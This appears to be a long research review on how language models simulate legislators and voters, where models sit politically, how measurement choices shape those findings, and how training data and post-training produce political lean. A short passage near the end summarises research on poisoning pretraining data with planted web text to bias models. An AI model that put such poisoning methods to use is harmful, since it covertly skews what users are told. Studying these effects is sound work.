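But the votes are not balanced within each group. The paper doesn't report the split by group, but its other figures make an estimate possible. AGAINST votes are only 12% of the training data, compared with half of the test and development sets, so a group that often votes AGAINST is more common in those two sets. ID, for example, accounts for 6% of the training speeches and 16% of the test speeches. If the researchers drew the votes at random within each type, a group with F votes FOR and A votes AGAINST in the whole dataset should appear in the two balanced sets about

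0.085F + 0.403A

times. Each group's total, F + A, is known, so the two numbers can be worked out. The table compares the resulting estimates with the accuracy of GPT-4o and of LLaMA-3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, when the prompt did not name the group.

| Group | AGAINST votes (estimate) | Always giving the group's usual answer | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (The Left) | 70% | 70% | 75% | 47% |
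| Greens/EFA | 37% | 63% | 66% | 61% |
| S&D | 9% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Renew | 12% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| EPP | 25% | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| ECR | 80% | 80% | 84% | 54% |
| ID | 94% | 94% | 86% | 60% |

GPT-4o was most accurate on groups that nearly always vote the same way, whether FOR or AGAINST. Its accuracy on each group had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the score from always guessing that group's usual vote. ID was easy to predict because its members in the test set almost always voted AGAINST, while the Greens and The Left were harder because their votes were mixed. In the simulation by Kreutner and colleagues, The Left scored higher than ID because it voted FOR more often.

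Yang and colleagues suggest instead that far-right speeches are more uniform and direct, which may also contribute. In the errors they examined, GPT-4o often mistook criticism for opposition, for example when a speaker complained about slow implementation but supported the proposal. Groups that criticise a law and then vote for it would be especially hard to predict.

LLaMA-3.2 showed the familiar advantage for mainstream groups because it leaned heavily towards FOR. GPT-4o also leaned this way when it had less information. When the researchers removed the speech and left only the topic and the member's gender, both models answered FOR almost every time and their accuracy fell to about 50%.

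Adding the group to the prompt helped less than in the other simulation, because the speech already revealed a lot. GPT-4o's accuracy on ID rose from 86% to 89%. The biggest improvement was Gemini 2.5's on ECR, from 76% to 87%, but LLaMA-3.2 became slightly less accurate on ECR.

### Simulated voters

Researchers also use personas to simulate ordinary voters. The model can't recognise a simulated voter by name, and choosing a party has no equivalent of always voting FOR. If models still have trouble with the far right, a tendency to vote FOR can't be the reason.

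*Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict how 1,905 survey respondents voted in Germany's 2017 election from details such as their age, income, religion, party loyalty and views on immigration. The model was right 46% of the time. Its F1 score was about 0.6 for voters of the centre-right CDU/CSU but only about 0.3 for those of the far-right AfD and the liberal FDP. It also overestimated the vote for the Greens and the Left party.

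An ordinary statistical model using the same information reached an F1 of 0.62 overall and more than 0.5 for both the AfD and the FDP. It was fitted to these respondents, which gave it an advantage, but its results show that the descriptions contained useful information that GPT-3.5 missed. GPT-3.5 relied heavily on which party people identified with. That worked for loyal supporters, but only about half of AfD and FDP voters identified with the party they voted for. GPT-3.5 was also less likely to predict a Green vote for people who wanted less immigration, but no more likely to predict an AfD vote for them.

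This error differs from a general pull towards the centre, since the FDP belongs to the liberal family that Renew represents in the European Parliament. A party can be hard to predict because its voters are loosely attached to it, whatever its political position.

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, identified patterns of internal activity associated with German parties in 14 open models and measured how strongly different voter descriptions triggered those patterns. The simulated voters differed less between social groups than respondents to the 2021 election survey did.

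Before the 2024 European election, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues ran a larger test with GPT-4-Turbo, using descriptions of about 26,000 people from all 27 member states (*United in Diversity?*, 2025). The model predicted an average turnout of 83%, but actual turnout was 49%. It predicted the correct winner in 11 countries. Its errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. LMU Munich's *GPT based predictions for the European elections differ greatly from conventional polls* (2024) reports that it underestimated the far right in Germany. Predictions were worse when the descriptions left out people's political attitudes. Across regions, they were worst in eastern Europe, especially in countries with Slavic languages.

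More detailed personas can make simulated votes less accurate if the model invents the details. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 simulated people per US state, with age, sex and race taken from census data. They then had models add income and occupation, then political views and hobbies, or write a free description of each person. The more the model wrote, the further left the simulated results of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections moved. In one test with Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election.

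The tilt came from the personas themselves, and it extended beyond politics. Simulated people with richer descriptions were more likely to prefer an environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The Wikipedia personas in the European Parliament simulation are less at risk of this tilt, because the model summarised an existing article instead of inventing a person.

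Simulated electorates don't always lean left, and the direction of the error depends on the model and the set-up. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election in seven swing states, all of which Donald Trump won. GPT-4o put the Republicans ahead in five of the states. One version of Qwen-Max put the Republicans ahead in six, and another in only two. In Arizona, which Trump won by about 5.5 points, Claude's simulated vote was 53.9% Republican and 18.3% Democratic.

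Language models can also overestimate far-right support when the prompt focuses on policy. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended parties to German survey respondents based on their views. It recommended the AfD to 29% of them, though just under 15% had voted for it. Recommending a party is different from predicting a vote, since people can agree with a party on some issues and still vote against it. But the result shows that a model can readily connect political views with the AfD when the prompt includes those views.

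Models trained on a person's own choices can predict that person's other choices without relying only on party labels. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) fine-tuned six models on the policy preferences of volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumed each volunteer supported every proposal of the candidate on their political side. A similar approach could help predict the votes of members of parliament who vote against their group, since their past votes are public.

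### Newer models

The paper by Kreutner and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it used models from 2024. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which reviews research on political simulation, still cites 0.793 as the result for the European Parliament. There appears to be no published replication with 2026 frontier models. Those models probably recognise many more members by name, so the results for name-only prompts are the most likely to be out of date.

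Repeating the experiment with the same 47 votes would not be a fair test, because newer models' training data probably includes reports of the results, and the models could recall a vote instead of predicting it. A replication would need votes from after the models' training cut-off, and these come from a Parliament in which ID no longer exists and the governing groups don't always vote together. It would also need new baselines for each group, preferably with a separate one for groups that usually vote AGAINST.

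## Where models stand between the parties when they answer as themselves

Researchers estimate a model's own political position by comparing its default answers with those that parties and legislators gave to the same questions or bills. Some report that models lean left, others that they are centrist, and a few report both. The results differ partly because of the questions and partly because of how the models are placed. A model can also be placed in the middle of the parties without giving any moderate answers.

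### From answers to a position

The simplest method is to measure agreement. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council. Each question has four possible answers, scored as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) and 100 (yes). If a is the model's answer and b is a member's, then

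agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a − b)² / 100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" where a member answers "yes" scores 93.75 on that question, and a flat contradiction scores 0.

The other method is to draw a map. Barmettler used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of questions that best separate the members and uses them as axes. Only the members' answers determine the axes, and each model's position is then calculated from its own answers. Two axes captured 66.8% of the variation among members. The map leaves out the rest, so a model can appear close to a party and still disagree with it on many questions.

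*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) places models on two existing scales from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which scores parties on an economic left-right scale and on a cultural scale from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts these scores from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In tests that left out one party at a time, the votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert scores. The method is less reliable for models, because the regression produces a position for any list of votes, even one that resembles no party's.

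### Answers to policy questions

On the map of the Swiss questionnaire, all 66 models form a tight cluster to the left of the average member, nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party (Die Mitte). But their agreement scores are generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In 37 of the models, though, agreement doesn't fall steadily from left to right, most often because it peaks at the Green Liberals.

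The Swiss People's Party supplied 58 of the 184 members, which pulls the average to the right, so a model can be left of the average member and still close to a centre party. Leading models from different families agreed with each other more (92.3% on average) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%), and the developer's country made no detectable difference.

German questions give a similar result. For *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 federal election to several open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. They calculated how well each model's answers matched each party's, then imagined a parliament in which a party's seats depend on that match. The model's position is the average position of the seats:

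θ = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is a party's number of seats and pᵢ its place in the chamber: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. Every model scored left of zero. The average lean was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the larger ones.

These percentages understate the differences behind them. If a model matches Die Linke on 80% of the questionnaire, the SPD on 75%, the Greens on 80%, the CDU/CSU on 40% and the AfD on 30%, and seats are proportional to these figures, its lean is only 22%. The score also treats the Greens as the centre because of where they sit, so a model that agreed with only the Greens would count as perfectly centrist.

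The link with size is uncertain because it is based on a handful of models. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared larger and smaller post-trained models within the Llama and Falcon families and found little difference.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), since extended to newer models, compared models with American voters using 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 people. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a US voter but gave it no party or personal details. All 41 models in this comparison landed on the Democratic side. GPT-4o and several others were further left than the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were to the left of the average woman in the survey.

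### Votes on real proposals

Statements in a questionnaire are short and usually mention no costs. Barmettler therefore also gave models 48 proposals on which the Swiss voted in federal referendums between March 2021 and March 2026. The models read the summary of each proposal from the government's official booklet and answered yes or no, and Barmettler compared their answers with the parties' voting recommendations. Eight leading models answered often enough for their answers to be usable.

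On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, all eight moved away from the left, and the Centre party was ahead by 22 points. Five of the eight agreed with it more than with any other party. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted on the referendums.

Barmettler suggests that models accept progressive principles but become cautious when they see a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will move away from those parties even if it has no preference for the right. Grok and Mistral clearly behaved this way, voting no on 94% and 83% of the proposals respectively, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. The other six models approved between 45% and 65%, so blanket rejection can't explain their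 shift.

The topics may explain some of it, because the questionnaire and the referendums cover different policies. A fair test of caution would present the same policy in both forms. The models may also remember the referendum results, since GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler argues that remembering results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with, but it would if the Centre party was usually on the winning side. Two models did only slightly worse on votes held after their release, although there were just eight such votes for each model.

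Models do not always move to the centre when given real proposals. Chen and colleagues had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They used only the part of each motion containing the requested action, to exclude persuasive introductions. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

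| Country | Nearest parties on the map | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Economic scale: social liberals (D66), GreenLeft–Labour, Volt; cultural scale: DENK, Christian Union, Christian Democrats | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Far-right PVV and FvD |
| Norway | Labour, Socialist Left, Red, Greens | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
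| Spain | Socialists (PSOE), Catalan parties ERC and Junts | Left-wing parties | Conservative PP, far-right Vox |

The agreement scores are higher for the left in all three countries. This need not contradict the Swiss referendums, because a motion may only express a view or ask the government to act, so it is closer to a questionnaire statement than to a law with a budget.

The models look more moderate on the Dutch map than in the Dutch agreement scores. Progressive parties score about 1 or 2 on the cultural scale, but the models score about 5 or 6, near the Christian Democrats. The models may be culturally moderate, or they may vote progressively on some motions and conservatively on others, so that the votes cancel out.

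The US Congress has no centre party to compare a model with. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote as members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards. They used W-NOMINATE, which is related to DW-NOMINATE and also places legislators by their votes. On the main dimension, Democrats and Republicans form two nearly separate blocs, and the models are spread across most of the gap between them. The models therefore look moderate compared with legislators, even though their views look like those of committed Democrats when the comparison is with voters.

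The order of the models changes too. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE is the reverse. Aldahoul and colleagues note that a bill's description rarely makes clear which side is liberal. Models that can't identify the liberal side will vote inconsistently and end up nearer the middle.

Models without a persona approved most of the European Parliament proposals they were given. Kreutner and colleagues gave four models the 47 proposals and the speeches from their main simulation, and told them only to be a helpful assistant. Llama3-8B voted for 46 proposals, and Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B voted for 43 each. These three models' votes were closest to the group lines of S&D and Renew. Qwen-7B approved 39 proposals, abstained on five and opposed three, and its votes were closest to the Greens' line.

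The researchers consider this consistent with the progressive, centre-left bias found in earlier work. But a model that always answered FOR would match S&D's majority on 45 of the 47 votes, Renew's on virtually all of them and ID's on only about a quarter. The default votes are therefore poor evidence that the models share the views of S&D or Renew.

### How a model can look centrist

Approving everything is one of several habits that can put a model next to centre parties. Faulborn and colleagues designed a measure that guards against it. They took 89 political statements and had GPT-4 write a politically opposite version of each. A statement in favour of a strong leader who can ignore parliament, for example, became one in favour of a leader who works with parliament. They then calculated a bias for the left-wing statements and another for the right-wing ones:

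bias = share of answers that agree − share that disagree

score = (bias on right-wing statements − bias on left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 on both sides, so it scores zero and no longer resembles the party that says yes most often.

A score of zero can still mean several things. Suppose a test has one left-wing and one right-wing statement on each of four issues: welfare, climate, policing and immigration. Five invented models give these answers:

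| Model's behaviour | Bias on left-wing statements | Bias on right-wing statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the left side on all four issues | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Takes the left side on welfare and climate, the right side on policing and immigration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with all eight statements | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Answers "neutral" to all eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagrees with all eight statements | −1 | −1 | 0 |

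The second model never takes a middle position. It gives left-wing answers on welfare and climate and right-wing answers on policing and immigration. Its average is zero only because the test has two issues of each kind. If the test had three questions on welfare and climate for every one on policing and immigration, the same model would score −0.5.

The last model may reject every statement because its positions are centrist and the statements are too extreme, or because it rejects any statement it is given. A test would need to include compromises that a centrist would accept to distinguish between these explanations.

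Researchers can detect a model's tendency to agree by reversing the text it reads. When Kreutner and colleagues reversed the speeches, Llama3-8B's approvals without a persona fell from 46 to 38, and Llama3-70B's fell slightly more. The two Qwen models voted the same way as before. Either they tend to approve proposals, or they judged them by their titles, which had not changed. Reversing the proposals themselves would show which explanation is right.

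The Swiss referendums provide clearer evidence, because the same proposals exist in several languages. Llama 4 Maverick approved 54% of them in French and 94% in Italian, a difference that no consistent political view could explain. The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish results need a similar check, because if left-wing parties vote for more motions than others do, a model that tends to answer "for" will seem to agree with the left.

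On the Wahl-O-Mat, "neutral" counts as half a match with any party that takes a clear position. A model that always answered "neutral" would match such parties equally and have a lean of zero. In practice, the model Simplescaling S1 answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 German statements, but to none when Exler and colleagues translated them into English. They note that neutral answers tend to bring a model closer to various parties and are not the same as a centrist position.

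Refusals can have the same effect, depending on how researchers treat them. Barmettler replaced missing questionnaire answers with the midpoint, 50, which could make a model look more moderate. This is less of a concern because the analysis leaves out models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, and because the models remained left of the average member when Barmettler filled the gaps with other values.

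A test that allows only "for" or "against" hides hesitation completely. Chen and colleagues recovered some of it from the probabilities that a model gives to the two words:

certainty = max(P₊, P₋) / (P₊ + P₋)

A value of 0.5 means the model is as likely to give one answer as the other, and 1 means it always gives the same answer. The two GPT models were nearly always close to 1, so their votes didn't come from near-even splits between the two answers. Llama2-7B's values were much lower, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions.

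The best evidence that averaging can make some models look more moderate than they are comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who scored each model separately by issue. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. The researchers argue that models' apparent moderation is the net result of such opposing positions. But their figures suggest there are too few strongly conservative positions to balance the liberal ones. Across all models and issues, roughly half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

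The researchers also measured inconsistency by giving each conservative answer a value of +1 and each liberal answer −1 and calculating the variance. With only these two values, the variance is

variance = 1 − m²

where m is the average answer. It therefore contains no information beyond how far the average is from zero. The models' mean variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 to about 73%. The measure can't separate a mixture of strong views from a set of mild ones, because people and models could only support or oppose each policy.

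Aldahoul and colleagues studied longer answers, using political questions that real users had put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the questions to five other models and had three more models judge the responses. In 883 conversations, the judges rated 12.8% of the original answers liberal, 6.5% conservative and the rest neutral, a net liberal lean of about 6 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had almost the same net lean, about 7 points, but more of its answers took a side, with 20.4% rated liberal and 13.4% conservative. It leaned left on criminal justice and economic systems and right on military matters and surveillance. The judges agreed with one another only modestly, so the exact shares are uncertain.

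### Wording and answer format

Small changes in wording affect some models much more than others. Faulborn and colleagues combined ten ways of asking with three versions of each statement and collected 88,110 answers from 11 models. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when they asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond". Post-trained models stayed on the left or near the centre, although GPT-3.5 moved a lot within that range. Asking for a number from 1 to 5 instead of a written answer caused larger shifts, in no consistent direction.

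The choice of questionnaire also affects where a model appears to stand. Many earlier studies used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with little documentation. It made GPT-3.5 look further left than questions from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, did. GPT-3.5 agreed with a quiz statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a survey statement that government should do more to ensure everyone is provided for. A researcher who used only one of these statements would place the model on the right or the left depending on which one they chose.

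Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their voter survey with different instructions and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.77 when they reworded the instruction to answer as a voter, 0.72 when they dropped the role and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer "as an LLM". So the role of voter doesn't create the liberal lean, but it changes some answers.

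These averages cover only the 33 models that took a position on at least half the questions under every wording, which excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers could compare 77% of its answers with the reworded voter instructions, 36% without the role and 15% when it answered as a language model. Asking a model to answer as itself may thus produce mostly refusals, and a ranking that leaves them out covers only the models that answer more often. Refusals also depend on context. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the Swiss referendum questions in German when it was given only the summary, but 13% when it was given the whole booklet.

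The order of the options can determine where a very small model is placed politically. Llama 3.2 1B was among the most liberal models in the congressional comparison, but when the researchers shuffled "yay", "nay" and "abstain", its answers across the different orders agreed no more often than they would by chance, so its placement is not evidence of its politics.

Larger models answer more consistently. In the Dutch and Norwegian tests, rewording the prompt changed some individual votes by small models but very few by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini, and the overall pattern of party agreement held. Translating the German statements into English raised the average lean only from 13.5% to 15.0%, though it changed Llama 2 7B's lean by 6.8 points. A leftward lean across many questions is therefore more reliable than a model's answer to any one of them.

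### When "left-leaning" and "centrist" are correct

Most post-trained models lean left when they answer policy questions. They do so on the Swiss and German questionnaires and the American voter survey, and their agreement scores on parliamentary motions point the same way. "Left-leaning" is relative to whom the models are compared with. On the score that Exler and colleagues use, the Bundestag elected in 2025 is 37% to the right of zero, so a model at exactly zero would still be well to the left of the chamber.

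"Centrist" fits the models' votes on Swiss referendums, where most models agreed more with the Centre party than with the left. It also fits the models' positions on the Swiss questionnaire map, but not their agreement scores. In the United States, it can only mean that a model falls between the two parties, and almost no legislator votes that way. In the European Parliament, it may mean only that a model approves everything.

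The same answers can also be labelled differently in different countries. A model with centre-left views is close to Labour in Norway and the Socialists in Spain, both large mainstream parties, so it can be left-leaning on an expert scale and also close to a party that often governs. In the Swiss National Council, a single model could be left of the average member, nearest to the Green Liberals on the map and most often in agreement with the Social Democrats.

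## Where the political lean comes from: training data and post-training

A model's leftward lean on policy questions could come from its pretraining text, from the examples and preferences developers use in post-training, or from both. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check. A few models have open corpora, which let researchers compare the politics of the text with the politics of the model's answers.

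### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They chose models whose corpora don't overlap, so that any lean the models share can't come from a shared dataset. The figures here are from the paper's 2026 revision.

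Dolma 3, the main corpus for OLMo 3, takes up about four terabytes, far too much to classify in full, so the researchers drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document in a stream the same chance of selection. They left out collections of code and mathematics and removed documents that weren't in English.

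OLMo 3's post-training data is also open. One set contains example conversations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The other contains pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other.

Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one of them labelled a document left or right, that label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

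| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT set | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
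| DPO set | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training sets contain proportionally less political text than the pretraining corpora (about 2.5% of documents compared with 5.4%), but their political text is much more one-sided.

Some of the imbalance in post-training may come from safety examples. When the researchers sorted the political documents by topic, two of the common topics in the SFT set had keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "inclusive". These look like refusals of offensive requests. The classifier's instructions listed social justice as a sign of left-leaning text, so the classifier could have labelled some of these refusals left-leaning even if they took no position on policy.

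### How reliable the labels are

The classifier finds right-leaning documents more reliably than left-leaning ones. On 2,923 human-labelled articles from popular American news sites, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It did better on 145 documents from Dolma, finding 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. It usually labelled the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral, so the real imbalance could be larger than the table shows.

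False positives are harder to assess. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. The rate must be much lower in Dolma 3, where it gave only 6% of all documents either label. But if it mislabelled just 2% of the neutral documents there, they would make up nearly a third of those it called political. The Dolma test set contained no neutral documents, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier mislabels ordinary web pages or which label it gives them more often.

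The classifier also used an American scale, on which left meant Democratic or progressive views and right meant Republican or conservative ones. Its instructions listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the tax's official name in the United States. A text defending public health insurance would probably count as left-leaning, but many centre-right parties in Europe would agree with it. The ratios therefore don't compare text that favours S&D with text that favours the EPP.

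Ceron and colleagues also checked the documents' sources. They matched web addresses to 94 news outlets and found that 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the share would have been almost as high if every outlet had contributed the same number of documents.

### Comparing the text with models' answers

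To compare data and models, the researchers needed to know which policies the documents support. They had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. For each policy, they calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. The result runs from −1, if every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, if every one supports it. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. The next table applies the formula to all eight policies.

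| Policy | Usual side | Support | Oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | Left | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| More social welfare | Left | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
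| Restrictive financial policy (such as spending cuts) | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The text leans left on all eight policies, though only slightly on migration and on law and order. The position labels also contain errors. In a test, when GPT-5.4 mini assigned a position on law and order, it was right only 69% of the time.

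To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. They presented each statement in six versions with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers for each of eight policies and calculated how closely each model's stances matched those of its training data.

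The average correlation across seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88. The correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the five pairs involving OLMo 3 and was 0.88 for Falcon2 with RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, perhaps because Pythia often failed to give a usable answer.

Each correlation uses only eight policies, so the margins of error are wide. For Falcon2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairs come from versions of OLMo 3, so the average also depends heavily on one model family.

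A more serious problem is that any two left-leaning sets of stances will correlate strongly on these policies. A model that scored +0.5 on all four left-wing policies and −0.5 on all four right-wing ones would make no distinction between, say, the environment and foreign policy. Its correlation with the RefinedWeb stances would still be 0.91, higher than Falcon2's. The correlations therefore show mainly that the models and their data both lean left. A stricter test would look only at the left-wing policies, or only at the right-wing ones, and check whether a model's stances are strongest on the same policies as those in its training data.

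Law and order gives some sign of a closer match. It is one of the weakest stances in most of the datasets, and most of the models have a weak stance on it too. But the pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model should match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

A more one-sided corpus also doesn't clearly produce a more one-sided model. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content among the pretraining corpora, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, has the weakest lean of the models and even slightly favours restricting migration. Pythia's unusable answers make this weak evidence, but it doesn't support a simple link between the ratio and the lean. Ceron and colleagues stress that they found only an association, and that changing the data wouldn't necessarily change a model's stances in proportion.

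### What the neutral label hides

The study can't show whether training data favour the centre, because it classed centrist documents as neutral, along with everything that isn't political. An article arguing for a compromise between the EPP and S&D and a Python exercise would both count as neutral.

A model probably also learns much of what it knows about politicians from neutral text. A news report of a vote or a short biography can link a member's name to a political group without taking a side. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, 658 (about 2%) fell under "Government and Elections", but they didn't count which politicians or parties appeared in them. Among the political documents, the only politicians in the topic keywords were Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Narendra Modi and Clinton. A study that counts opinions can help explain a model's stance, but it shows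 almost nothing about how well the data covers an ordinary member of parliament.

### Training on different text

Researchers can test whether training data causes a political lean by training a model on more text of one kind and measuring what changes. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of news and Reddit posts. They then measured the results with the Political Compass Test, which has a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

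Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were small, though. News moved that score by an average of 0.64 points and Reddit posts by 1.60. The experiment can't show much about centrist text, because the "centre" Reddit posts came from forums that weren't about politics.

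In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found close matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

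The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, and a random selection from CulturaX. After each round, they gave the model ordinary post-training in English. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and some from the government's scripts.

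Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had human readers compare them. The readers judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language one about half the time.

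The researchers also compared answers about 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons show only correlations, but together with the training experiment they make it plausible that governments can influence models through what the media publish. This would favour whoever controls the media, whether or not they are near the political centre.

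Someone could also try to give a model a political lean on purpose by planting text in its training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that text planted on ordinary web pages can survive the filtering of training data. In controlled experiments, such text made small models favour one company over a rival. Post-training weakened this effect and, in the larger of these models, removed most of it. They didn't test politicians or parties, so it is unclear how well a campaign for a party would work.

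The results from China and from the company experiments seem to conflict, because the effect in Chinese remained strong after post-training. The difference may arise because post-training does less to weaken a lean in a language it doesn't cover. Waight and colleagues used English post-training and asked their questions in Chinese, whereas Graf and colleagues used English throughout.

### Before and after post-training

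The most direct way to measure the effect of post-training is to test the same model before and after it. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the American voter survey on which all their post-trained models scored on the Democratic side. On its scale, the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.

The base versions of Qwen, Falcon and Llama were mostly near the political centre. After post-training, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. Llama moved less because its base model was already left of centre, at −1.7. Faulborn and colleagues also found that post-trained models were generally further left than base models.

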